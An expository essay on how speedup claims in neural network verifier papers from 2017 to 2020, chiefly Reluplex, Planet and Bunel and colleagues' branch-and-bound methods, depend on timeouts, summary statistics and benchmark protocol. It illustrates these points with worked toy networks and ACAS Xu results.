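# Speedup claims in neural network verifier papers, 2017 to 2020

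## What a speedup between two verifiers measures

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given region. A network that steers an aircraft, for instance, should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. Simulation cannot prove this, because even after 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number run in earlier certification work on collision avoidance, the network may still give a wrong advisory on an input that was not tested.

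*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could handle networks of 300 hidden units, when earlier dedicated tools had managed a few dozen at most. Over the next three years, papers on rival verifiers reported speedups of tens to thousands of times over Reluplex or over each other's tools. On a single problem, the speedup is the baseline tool's time divided by the new tool's time. Over a set of problems, some of which the baseline never finishes, it also depends on choices that have little to do with either program.

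### A query and its answers

Researchers time verifiers on queries. A query is one network paired with one property and one input region. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden units that apply the ReLU function, max(x, 0):

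a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)  
b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0)  
y = −a − b

The property is that the output y stays above −5. Only one of the two units can be positive at a time, so y equals −|x₁ + x₂|. Its lowest value is −4, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the property is true.

Verifiers search for a counterexample to a property. The answer here is UNSAT, meaning that no counterexample exists and the property is true. If the property were y > −3, the point (2, 2) would violate it and the answer would be SAT, meaning that a counterexample exists and the property is false. On a SAT query, a verifier can stop at the first counterexample, so a lucky search order saves a lot of time, whereas on an UNSAT query it has to rule out the whole region. A tool may be fast on one kind of query and slow on the other, so any average depends on the mix of the two in the test set.

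The fastest way to analyze the toy query is interval arithmetic, which pushes the input ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and y is at least −8. That bound is valid but too loose to be useful here, because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that a and b cannot both be large. A verifier that stopped here would have to answer "unknown". Such a verifier is called incomplete, meaning that its proofs are valid but it may fail to reach a verdict. A complete verifier, given enough time and exact arithmetic, answers every query correctly. However, Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex in floating point because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and they acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee correct answers.

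A paper that reports a speedup of an incomplete verifier over a complete one should also report the share of queries that ended in "unknown".

### Why comparison has to be experimental

A ReLU is either active (passing its input through) or inactive (returning zero). Once the state of every ReLU is known, the network is linear and the query becomes a linear program (LP), an optimisation under linear constraints, which standard solvers handle well. However, a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

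ACAS Xu is the most common test set in this literature. Katz and colleagues released it with Reluplex, and it consists of 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and 5 outputs that score the possible advisories.

With 300 ReLUs, a verifier that tried every combination would face about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs. Katz and colleagues argued that no method avoids this kind of growth in general, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. To show that the problem is this hard, they translated 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found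 gaps in both halves of the proof. The argument for quick checking put no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need, and the translation from 3-SAT encoded true and false as ranges of real numbers in a way that did not work as described. They repaired both, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem is already hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the method behind that result still tries the combinations, so it is impractical at 300 ReLUs.

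This kind of theory applies to every complete verifier, so it does not help a user predict which of two tools will finish first on a particular aircraft network. Bunel and colleagues therefore concluded that a meaningful comparison has to be experimental.

Most complete verifiers timed in these experiments use some form of branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on the output over the whole input region. If the bound is high enough to exclude a counterexample, the query is finished. If not, the verifier splits the query into smaller ones, either by cutting the input region in two (input splitting) or by fixing one ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other (ReLU splitting). It discards each part whose bound rules out a counterexample and splits the rest again. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed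 that Reluplex and Planet, a contemporary verifier by Ehlers, both fit this description. Total time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time spent on each, so a tool can be faster by solving fewer subproblems or by solving each one more quickly.

In the toy query, interval arithmetic fails on the full square (y ≥ −8) and on each half (y ≥ −6), but it gives y ≥ −4 on each quarter, which is enough. That takes seven bounds, each quick to compute. Planet's method replaces each ReLU with the tightest set of linear constraints that contains it, then solves the resulting linear program. It gets y ≥ −4 on the full square without splitting it. (The 2020 paper prints −3, which must be a mistake, since the network's output reaches −4.) Whether one linear program takes longer than seven rounds of interval arithmetic depends on the size of the network and the quality of the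 LP solver.

On real networks, both factors can differ greatly between verifiers. Bunel and colleagues measured both in 2020 on 20 ACAS Xu queries. Planet took 0.0015 seconds on an average subproblem, Reluplex 0.30 seconds, and BaBSB, one of their own methods, 1.81 seconds. At those rates, Planet would get through 4.8 million subproblems in two hours and BaBSB about 4,000. BaBSB still solved more queries because it needed far fewer subproblems, since it recomputed tight bounds on each one and chose its splits carefully. The time per subproblem also depends on the implementation language and the LP solver, which differed between these tools.

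### Five ways to summarise a speedup

Suppose two tools run on n queries. Write bᵢ for the baseline's time on query i, tᵢ for the new tool's time, and rᵢ = bᵢ / tᵢ for the speedup on that query. The usual summaries are:

- The ratio of total times, (b₁ + … + bₙ) / (t₁ + … + tₙ).
- The arithmetic mean of the ratios, (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n.
- The geometric mean of the ratios, (r₁ × … × rₙ)^(1/n).
- The median of the ratios: the middle value once they are in order, or the average of the middle two.
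- The ratio of times to a matched solved rate. The solved rate is the share of queries that a tool answers correctly within the time allowed. One picks a rate, finds the smallest time limit per query at which each tool reaches it, and divides. On a cactus plot, which shows how many queries a tool solves as the time limit grows, this is the horizontal gap between two curves.

Here is an invented case with four queries and a timeout of 7,200 seconds, after which the experimenter stops the run.

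| Query | Baseline (s) | New tool (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 4 | stopped at 7,200 | 3,600 | at least 2 |

If the experimenter enters the stopped run as 7,200 seconds, which is common practice, the totals are 8,310 and 4,102 seconds, a ratio of about 2.0. The arithmetic mean of the four ratios is 28.5, the geometric mean about 8 and the median 6. All four figures come from the same eight runs, and any of them could appear in a paper as "the speedup".

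Now suppose the experimenter raises the timeout to 72,000 seconds and the baseline still does not finish query 4. Both programs are unchanged, and they solve the same queries as before.

| Summary | Timeout 7,200 s | Timeout 72,000 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of totals | 2.0 | 17.8 |
| Arithmetic mean | 28.5 | 33 |
| Geometric mean | 8.0 | 14.1 |
| Median | 6 | 15 |
| Time to solve 75% of queries | 2 | 2 |

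The ratio of totals has risen almost ninefold because it is an average of the per-query ratios, weighted by the new tool's time on each query. Query 4 takes up 88% of the new tool's total time, so its speedup largely determines the ratio of totals, and the experimenter set that speedup by choosing the timeout. Every entry in the first four rows is a lower bound, because the baseline's true time on that query is known only to exceed the limit. Readers can't tell this from a paper that reports "18 times faster" with neither the words "at least" nor the number of timeouts.

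Dropping the unfinished query does not help much. On the three queries that both tools solved, the ratio of totals is 2.2 and the arithmetic mean is 37, but this comparison omits the one query that only the new tool could answer. Lowering the timeout to 600 seconds would make both tools run out of time on query 4, which would then enter the averages as 600/600 = 1 regardless of which tool is faster.

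The speedup at a matched solved rate is steadier because it doesn't depend on the overall timeout. To solve 75% of the queries, the baseline needs a limit of 1,000 seconds and the new tool needs 500, a speedup of 2. But the result depends on the rate chosen. At 50% solved, the baseline needs 100 seconds and the new tool needs 1, a speedup of 100. The measure also ignores which queries each tool solved, and these may differ even when the rates match.

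In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned against taking the arithmetic mean of normalised results and recommended the geometric mean. For the four queries at the original timeout, the arithmetic mean of baseline time over new time is 28.5, but the arithmetic mean of new time over baseline time is 0.28, which suggests a speedup of only 3.6. The geometric means of the same ratios are 8 and 1/8, so the speedup is 8 whichever time is the denominator.

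Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He argued that users care about the time it takes to finish their work, so one should add up the times before normalising them. In his example, one computer takes 1 second and 1,000 seconds on two programs, and another takes 10 and 100. The geometric mean is the same for both computers, although the second finishes the pair of programs in about a ninth of the time.

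Smith's argument seems sound if every program finishes and the test programs resemble the user's real workload. Verifier benchmarks usually fail the first condition and often the second. In the invented case, runs that time out account for 87% of the baseline's total time at the lower timeout and more than 98% at the higher one. Total time is therefore a sound measure for verifiers only when nearly every run finishes. Otherwise, it is safer to report the solved rate at a stated timeout, along with the time each verifier takes to reach the same solved rates.

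### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Even a well-chosen summary compares two programs only if the experimenter keeps everything else the same. The protocol that Bunel and colleagues used in 2020 is a useful guide to what to keep the same, partly because they acknowledged where it fell short.

- The queries. Both tools need the same networks, properties and input regions. Difficulty depends on more than network size: Bunel and colleagues found that a wider region around an image can make a query harder on the same network, and that properties which hold or fail by a wide margin are much easier than close calls.
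- The timeout, and the memory limit with it. They allowed two hours per query, or one hour on two large sets of image queries, and 20 GB of memory.
- The machine and the number of cores. They ran each tool on a single core of the same processor model. Branch and bound produces many subproblems that can run side by side, so a tool with twenty cores could appear up to twenty times faster with no change to its method.
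- The LP solver. This is where their comparison was uneven. Reluplex and Planet kept the open-source solver GLPK, while the other methods that needed an LP solver used Gurobi, a commercial one and potentially faster. The authors asked readers to bear the difference in mind. Some part of any speedup over Reluplex in those tests may belong to Gurobi.
- The settings. Many verifiers have options that affect speed, and developers know their own tool's options best. For ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, Bunel and colleagues took the main settings that its developers had suggested and left the rest at their defaults.
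- The question asked. Deciding whether y can fall below −5 is often easier than finding the exact minimum of y, and a tool that does the second is doing extra work. Katz and colleagues also broke some complex properties into several separate queries, where Bunel and colleagues posed each as one, so "time per query" can refer to different amounts of work.
- The checking of answers. When a tool reported SAT, Bunel and colleagues required a counterexample and tested it, and if it was invalid they did not count the query as solved, even where the property really was false. A wrong UNSAT is harder to catch, since it comes with no single input to test; the usual evidence against it is a valid counterexample from another tool. Without such checks, a verifier that returns a wrong answer after one second enters the averages as a very fast one.

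## Reluplex and Planet in 2017: two baselines never run against each other

Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex at a conference in Heidelberg in July 2017. Ehlers presented Planet in Pune that October and described it in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). Both programs split on ReLUs, but they differ in how soon they split and how much they compute beforehand.

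### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. The equations between the variables always hold, but some values may lie outside their bounds. At each step the algorithm adjusts a variable that is out of bounds, which may push others out. It stops when every value is within bounds, or when it finds an out-of-bounds variable that no adjustment can bring back, which means the constraints have no solution.

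Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily let the output differ from the ReLU of the input. Reluplex repairs out-of-bounds variables first. Once all the linear constraints hold, it picks a ReLU whose output does not match its input and changes one of the two values. This change may break a linear constraint, which Reluplex then repairs.

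The toy query from the previous section shows the cycle. The search is for inputs x₁ and x₂ between −2 and 2 that bring y = −a − b down to −5 or less. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, traced the first steps:

1. Every variable starts at 0, so y is too high. Simplex sets a = 1 and b = 4, which gives y = −5.
2. The inputs of both ReLUs are still 0, so neither matches its output. Reluplex repairs b by setting its input to 4.
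3. The input of b has to equal −x₁ − x₂, so simplex moves x₁ and x₂ to −2. This makes the input of a equal to −4, while its output is still 1.

Setting the output of a to 0 would repair that ReLU but raise y to −4, and the repairs would start again. They can never succeed, because the property is true. To avoid looping forever, Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Suppose it splits on a. If a is inactive, its output is 0 and b is at most 4, so y cannot fall below −4. If a is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so b is 0 and y again cannot fall below −4. Neither case contains a counterexample, so Reluplex returns UNSAT.

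When a query is satisfiable (SAT), the repairs alone may be enough to find a solution. Katz and colleagues worked through an example with a two-ReLU network that returns its input unchanged. They looked for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5, and Reluplex found one without splitting on either ReLU.

Reluplex gets much of its speed from the bounds it derives as it runs. If the lower bound on a ReLU's input rises above zero, that ReLU must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled the state of all the others. When derived bounds contradict each other, Reluplex also identifies which split is responsible. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, Reluplex can undo the last three at once instead of exploring the alternatives to each.

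### How Planet searches

Planet branches from the start. Its SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, treats the state of each ReLU as a true/false variable and begins assigning values. After each choice, Planet uses a linear program to check whether the states chosen so far are compatible with one another and with a counterexample. If they are not, the solver backtracks. If the linear program shows that these choices force another ReLU into one state, Planet fixes that ReLU without branching on it.

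Early in the search most ReLUs are undecided, and the linear program needs something to stand in for them. For a ReLU with input x between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, Planet requires the output z to satisfy

z ≥ 0  
z ≥ x  
z ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

These lines form the smallest triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU over that range. In the toy query both inputs lie between −4 and 4, so the third constraint gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Adding the two cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves a + b ≤ 4, which is the bound y ≥ −4 from the previous section. As Bunel and colleagues pointed out, Planet therefore finishes before it calls the SAT solver. Reluplex uses a looser relaxation and has to split.

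The tighter the bounds l and u, the tighter the triangle. Planet computes these bounds one layer at a time, first by interval arithmetic and then by solving linear programs for the smallest and largest value of each unit. It builds this approximation once, for the whole network and the whole input region, and keeps the original triangles even as the solver fixes some ReLUs and the true ranges of the others shrink. Each step therefore takes very little computation, but deep in the search the approximation is looser than it needs to be. Bunel and colleagues measured how much tighter the bounds become when a verifier rebuilds the approximation for each smaller region, and found the largest gains on deeper networks.

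Reluplex should do well when only a few ReLUs affect the answer, and Planet should do well when its triangle relaxations are tight enough to rule out most branches early.

### Reluplex against general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing programs. CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat are SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas that contain arithmetic. They used the fifth, Gurobi, as a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They ran eight simple queries on two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks, with a timeout of four hours. Each query checked whether one output could reach a given value, and in all eight cases it could.

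| Solver | Queries solved (of 8) | Times on solved queries (s) |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | none |
| Z3 | 0 | none |
| Yices | 2 | 1, 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040, 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Reluplex | 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |

Reluplex clearly solved more queries than Gurobi, but any single speedup figure depends heavily on how timeouts are counted. If each timeout counts as 14,400 seconds, Gurobi's total is 72,003 seconds and Reluplex's is 137, a ratio of more than 500. On the three queries that both finished, Gurobi was nearly six times faster, taking 3 seconds to Reluplex's 17. Every query was SAT, so the test did not measure how fast the programs prove properties.

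Gurobi's logs showed that it timed out whenever a query required it to branch. The encoding may be partly to blame. Katz and colleagues represented the state of each ReLU with yes/no variables and a very large constant M that switches constraints on and off. A mixed-integer solver first lets these variables take fractional values, and when M is huge, a tiny fraction is enough to switch a constraint off, so the relaxed problem barely restricts the ReLU. Bunel and colleagues built their own version of this method later in 2017 and calculated a separate M for each ReLU from Planet's approximation, which gives a tighter relaxation. Katz and colleagues' Gurobi result is therefore weak evidence about what mixed-integer solvers can do with a better encoding.

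### The ACAS Xu table

Later authors drew mainly on the second experiment, in which Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Properties 1 and 2 concern a distant and much slower intruder aircraft, and properties 3 and 4 an intruder directly ahead. Each of these four applies to most or all of the 45 networks. Properties 5 to 10 each concern one network and one kind of encounter. The last column below divides the published total by the number of networks on which Reluplex finished.

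| Property | Networks | Result | Total time (s) | Mean per finished network (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 394,517 | 9,622 |
| 2 | 36 | 1 UNSAT, 35 SAT | 82,882 | 2,302 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 UNSAT | 28,156 | 670 |
| 4 | 42 | 42 UNSAT | 12,475 | 297 |
| 5 | 1 | UNSAT | 19,355 | 19,355 |
| 6 | 1 | UNSAT | 180,288 | 180,288 |
| 7 | 1 | timeout | none given | none |
| 8 | 1 | SAT | 40,102 | 40,102 |
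| 9 | 1 | UNSAT | 99,634 | 99,634 |
| 10 | 1 | UNSAT | 19,944 | 19,944 |

Reluplex finished 166 of the 171 combinations of network and property, using about ten days of running time and three million splits. This was a strong result for 2017, but the table has several gaps as a baseline for speedups.

Katz and colleagues did not state the machine or timeout they used for these runs. The four-hour limit from the first experiment cannot have applied to each query. Property 6 covers two ranges of angle and compares "clear of conflict" with four rival advisories, so it may have taken as many as eight queries, but even then they would have averaged more than six hours each. The totals also leave out the time Reluplex spent on the five combinations it did not finish.

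How a later author combines these rows can change the reported speedup by a factor of more than thirty. A hypothetical verifier that took exactly 100 seconds on each of the 166 combinations that Reluplex finished would be 53 times faster by total time. The average of its speedups on the nine properties would be 414, because that average gives property 6, with one network, the same weight as property 4, with 42. The author could also write "up to 1,800 times faster", which is true of property 6, but on property 4 the new verifier would be only 3 times faster.

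Rerunning Reluplex avoids relying on times from an unknown machine, but the baseline then changes from paper to paper. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the rival verifier ReluVal, reported that Reluplex took 23,213 seconds on property 5, a fifth more than the original figure. It reported 43,200.01 seconds on property 8, almost exactly 12 hours, which suggests that the run reached a time limit. For one of the properties it added, it reported "more than 172,800 seconds", or 48 hours. If both figures were time limits, a rival with the same running time on both properties would have a speedup four times higher on the second, solely because the limit was longer.

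Reluplex's running time also depends on the input region. In a third experiment, Katz and colleagues used one ACAS Xu network to test whether a small change to the input could change the advisory. They tried five sizes of change at each of five input points. The 25 queries took from 1 to 14,560 seconds each, and the slowest accounted for 44% of the total time. At the largest size, Reluplex found a counterexample near one point in 2 seconds but needed four hours to rule one out near another. Choosing a different handful of these queries could give a very different baseline for the same network.

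### Planet's own tests

Ehlers tested Planet on a different problem, mainly using a network that predicts whether two vehicles on given paths will collide. It is much smaller than an ACAS Xu network, with 6 inputs, a layer of 40 units, a MaxPool layer, a layer of 19 ReLUs and 2 outputs. A MaxPool unit returns the largest of its inputs. Ehlers generated 500 queries by searching for the largest region around a training example over which the network's prediction stays the same.

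Ehlers ran Planet, Yices and Gurobi on these queries with a one-hour timeout on an Intel i5-4200U, a laptop processor. Unlike Katz and colleagues, he stated both the machine and the time limit. But he published the results only as a cactus plot, so readers cannot look up a program's time on a particular query or calculate a speedup ratio for it. He also timed Planet on a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He did not run Reluplex, which did not support MaxPool units.

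### Why Reluplex became the denominator

Katz and colleagues had put the Reluplex program, networks and experiments online, so anyone could use it as a baseline. But Ehlers had also released Planet's code and networks under an open-source licence, so availability cannot fully explain the choice of Reluplex.

The ACAS Xu results were probably more useful to later authors. They included a time in seconds for each named property, so later authors could copy the layout and add a column. The networks came from a recognisable safety problem. Many of the times were long, so a faster tool could report a large speedup, whereas the collision queries were easy for every tool that Bunel and colleagues tried. The paper by Katz and colleagues now has 1,327 citations in Scopus. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for a later verifier, calls the networks "the canonical benchmark for neural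 network verification".

Reluplex was still a baseline in 2020, when *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* compared a new method with it on properties 1 to 4. The paper noted that Reluplex does not run in parallel, which favours any competing method that uses several cores.

In November 2017, Bunel and colleagues wrote that the two approaches had "never been compared on common benchmarks", so nobody could say which was more promising or where each did better. The tools did not even read the same files. To run both on the same queries, Bunel and colleagues wrote software to convert between the two input formats, and they replaced each MaxPool unit with ReLUs that Reluplex could handle. A maximum of several numbers breaks down into maximums of two, and for two numbers

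max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − l, 0) + l

where l is a lower bound on x₂. The second ReLU is always active, since x₂ − l is never negative, and serves only to carry x₂ through the layer.

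## The first common test, by Bunel and colleagues, 2017 to 2018

Because both tools read the same queries, Bunel and colleagues could compare their speeds, and they added several methods of their own. They posted a draft on 1 November 2017 and published a heavily revised version at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2018. They reported a modest lead over Reluplex on the aircraft networks in the draft and claimed a speedup of "two orders of magnitude" in the published version.

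### One protocol for every tool

Bunel and colleagues ran each method on one core of an Intel i7-5930K, a desktop processor, with a limit of two hours and 20 GB of memory per query. They also checked every counterexample. *PLNN verification*, by Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, provides the code needed to repeat the comparison, including the scripts that convert queries for the other solvers.

Bunel and colleagues ran Reluplex and Planet as published, in C++. They wrote their own branch-and-bound methods in Python. They also wrote their own mixed-integer version, because they could not find an open-source one at the time.

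Bunel and colleagues put every property into a single form by adding layers to the end of the network. These layers reduce the outputs to one number, which is positive when the property holds. If advisory A should always score higher than advisory B, the number is A's score minus B's. If A should score higher than several other advisories, the number is the smallest of the differences, which MaxPool units can compute. The verifier then only has to decide whether the number can fall to zero or below.

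This gave every tool the same problem, though Reluplex had solved a slightly different one in 2017. Reluplex needs two ReLUs to represent the maximum of two numbers, so comparing one output with the other four adds six ReLUs to the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues had instead split some of these properties into several smaller queries. It is unclear which approach works better for Reluplex.

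### The four query sets

| Set | Queries | Used in | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 500 | 2017 and 2018 | Accuracy on close calls |
| ACAS Xu | 188 | 2017 and 2018 | Scaling to deeper networks |
| TwinStream | 81 | 2017 only | Proofs when hidden units are highly correlated |
| PCAMNIST | 27 | 2018 only | Effect of size, depth and margin |

Ehlers generated the CollisionDetection set for Planet. Each of his searches ended near the region size at which the prediction changes, so some queries lie very close to the border between SAT and UNSAT, where a small numerical error can produce the wrong answer. However, the network is shallow and the queries are quick to solve.

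The ACAS Xu set uses the networks and properties that Katz and colleagues released. It has 188 queries, whereas the results table from Katz and colleagues covered 171 combinations of network and property, so the two papers' success rates are based on different lists.

Bunel and colleagues built the other two sets themselves. For PCAMNIST, they processed the MNIST digits with principal component analysis, which describes each image by the directions in which the images vary most. They trained small networks to tell from the first few components whether the digit is odd or even. The base network has 10 inputs and 4 layers of 25 hidden units. Each of the other networks differs from it in one feature, with 5 to 784 inputs, 2 to 7 layers, or 10 to 100 units per layer. The property is that the score for "odd" never exceeds the score for "even" by more than a chosen amount. By changing that amount,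 they could make the property true or false by any margin.

Bunel and colleagues added PCAMNIST because the existing sets gave them no way to study these features separately. Running times rose with the number of inputs and the width of the layers. The trends were similar across methods, so a query that was hard for one tool was usually hard for the others. But PCAMNIST had only 27 queries, so one or two unusual networks could shape a trend. Bunel and colleagues advised caution about generalising from the set when they used it again in 2020.

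A TwinStream network consists of two identical copies of a smaller network, which receive the same inputs. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant m, the margin. The output therefore always equals m, so the property being verified, that the output is positive, is always true. The 81 queries combine three choices each for the number of inputs (5, 10 or 25), the number of layers (2, 4 or 5), the number of hidden units per layer in each copy (5, 10 or 25) and the margin (1, 10 or 100). The networks are untrained and have random weights.

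### What the 2017 draft found

The draft's ACAS Xu results favoured branch and bound:

| ACAS Xu, 2017 draft | Branch and bound | Reluplex | Reluplex ÷ branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries solved | 83.51% (157) | 79.79% (150) | |
| Mean time, SAT | 128 s | 2,078 s | 16.2 |
| Mean time, UNSAT | 734 s | 1,868 s | 2.5 |

Branch and bound solved only seven more queries than Reluplex. Its speed advantage was large on SAT queries and fairly small on UNSAT ones. The search for counterexamples may explain part of this difference. In the version Bunel and colleagues described in 2018, the verifier tests randomly sampled points in each subproblem and stops as soon as one violates the property, which cannot happen on an UNSAT query.

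The mean times must also leave out most of the unsolved queries. Branch and bound failed on 31 of the 188 queries. If each failure had counted as 7,200 seconds, those 31 alone would have brought its mean over the whole set to 1,187 seconds, which is higher than either of its published means. So each tool's mean covers roughly the queries it solved, and the two tools solved different sets. Solving a few extra hard queries raises a tool's mean, which makes these ratios a poor guide to the speedup on any one query.

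On CollisionDetection the order reversed, and Planet was the fastest. Results were similar in the 2018 version, where most methods solved every query within about ten seconds and Planet, Reluplex and the mixed-integer solver were the fastest. A small, shallow network requires little search, so a method that spends a long time on each subproblem cannot make up that time by solving fewer of them.

Branch and bound did worst on TwinStream, where it came last with 28.40%, or 23 queries out of 81.

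### Why twin networks are hard to verify

A person who knows how a TwinStream network is built can prove the property immediately, but a verifier that uses the triangle relaxation cannot, because it treats each ReLU separately and does not account for the two copies always agreeing.

An invented case with one ReLU in each copy shows the problem. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, write s = x₁ + x₂, and let

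y = max(s, 0) − max(s, 0) + 0.1

The output is always 0.1. But s ranges from −2 to 2, and at s = 0 the triangle allows each ReLU to return anything from 0 to 1. The linear program can set the first copy to 0 and the second to 1. This gives a lower bound of −0.9, so the verifier has to branch.

If it splits on one of the ReLUs, it finishes after that one split. In the part where s is at least 0, both copies are active, the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.1. In the other part, both are inactive and the bound is again 0.1. It computes three bounds in total, counting the first.

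Splitting on the inputs takes much longer. For a subproblem in which s lies between l (negative) and u (positive), the relaxation is wrong by up to

u × (−l) / (u − l)

The verifier has to keep cutting until this error falls below 0.1 everywhere. Cutting the square in half lowers the error from 1 to 0.67, and cutting each half again lowers it to 0.5 in the two quarters that the line s = 0 still crosses. If the verifier always cuts the longest side, it has to compute 59 bounds. With 25 inputs instead of two, it has far more directions to cut.

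The 2020 results partly fit this explanation. When Bunel and colleagues used TwinStream again that year, their two input-splitting methods did worst and the mixed-integer solver did best. However, two of their ReLU-splitting methods also did badly. They attributed reluBaB's result to the time it takes to recompute every bound with linear programs, which can outweigh the benefit of needing fewer subproblems. The other method, BaBSR, introduced that year, estimates the gain from splitting each ReLU as if the others would not change, which fails when the ReLUs are highly correlated.

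The 2018 NeurIPS paper leaves out TwinStream without giving a reason. Bunel and colleagues warned in 2020 that TwinStream's random weights may not resemble those of real networks. That would be a fair reason to drop it, but they did not say it was why they had. The omission removed the set on which their approach had done worst, so a reader of the 2018 paper alone would not know that branch and bound had failed on nearly three quarters of TwinStream's small networks.

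### What the new method does differently

The best method in the 2018 paper is BaBSB (branch and bound with smart branching). It splits on inputs, and its search differs from Planet's in two main ways.

The first difference is that BaBSB rebuilds the relaxation for every subproblem, while Planet keeps the original. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges from −4 to 4 over the full region. At input 0, the triangle allows an output of up to 2. If the verifier then cuts the region so that the same input ranges only from −1 to 1, Planet keeps the limit of 2, but BaBSB computes a new triangle that lowers the limit to 0.5. The difference grows from layer to layer, because a loose bound on one unit loosens the bounds on every unit it feeds.

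Rebuilding requires solving two linear programs per hidden unit, so a full rebuild on an ACAS Xu network can take about 600 linear programs, plus one more for the final bound. Planet typically solves one linear program after each choice.

The second difference is in how BaBSB decides which input to cut. The plain version, BaB, cuts the longest side of the region. This wastes effort when the input with the widest range has little influence on the output. Take another invented network, with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −3 and 3:

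y = −max(x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ − 0.1x₂, 0)

To prove that y stays above −3, a verifier that uses interval arithmetic starts with a lower bound of −4.6. Cutting the longest side, x₂, raises the bound only to −4.3, so the verifier has to cut both halves again and computes seven bounds in all. Cutting x₁ first gives −2.6 in both halves, so the proof takes only three bounds.

To choose which input to cut, smart branching computes a quick lower bound for each of the two halves that cutting each input would produce. It scores each input by the smaller of its two bounds and cuts the input with the highest score. With five inputs, each decision takes ten quick bounds.

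The quick bounds come from work by Kolter and Wong on training networks to resist small changes to their inputs. Every linear program that minimises something has a companion problem, called the dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original. An LP solver looks for the best such solution, but Kolter and Wong found a formula that gives a reasonable one in a single backward pass through the network. The bound is loose, but BaBSB only uses it to rank the possible cuts. After choosing a cut, BaBSB computes the real bounds with the LP solver.

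### Where "two orders of magnitude" comes from

The claim is based only on the ACAS Xu set. Reluplex, the best existing method on that set, solved 149 of the 188 queries (79.26%) within the two-hour limit. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) with a limit of one hour per query. According to Bunel and colleagues, BaBSB reached Reluplex's solved rate in two orders of magnitude less time.

This speedup compares times at the same solved rate, so unfinished runs don't have to be recorded at the timeout. The paper does not give BaBSB's time, but if Reluplex needed close to 7,200 seconds to reach 79.26%, a factor of 100 would put BaBSB at about 72 seconds. Reluplex may have solved its 149th query well before the limit, in which case the gap would be smaller. Bunel and colleagues also described the gap inconsistently, as "two orders of magnitude" in the abstract and "almost two" in the introduction. By 2020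 they had dropped the number from the abstract, and in the introduction they claimed "almost two" only "in some cases".

The choice of rate probably helped the new method. Near the end of its run a tool solves few new queries, so its curve on a cactus plot is nearly flat, and a small change in the solved rate can correspond to a large change in time. In the 2017 draft, Reluplex solved 150 queries under the same limits, one more than in 2018. A difference of one query at that end of the curve could noticeably change the speedup. Bunel and colleagues gave no figure for a lower rate, such as 50%.

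Two hours is also a short limit for Reluplex. Katz and colleagues had finished 97% of their 171 combinations in their own runs, which had no such limit. The 41 networks that Reluplex finished on property 1 took an average of 9,622 seconds (about 2.7 hours) each, and five of the single-network properties took between 5 and 50 hours. The time limit therefore probably caused much of the drop from 97% to 79%.

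With a longer time limit, the two tools would have been compared at a higher success rate, but that might not have helped Reluplex. BaBSB's success rate passed 98% within an hour per query, while the slowest combination that Reluplex finished in 2017 took 50 hours. This suggests that Reluplex was also at least 50 times slower at the highest success rates. The evidence is rough, because the two times come from different machines and Katz and colleagues may have counted several queries together, but it makes it unlikely that the two-hour limit explains the large gap.

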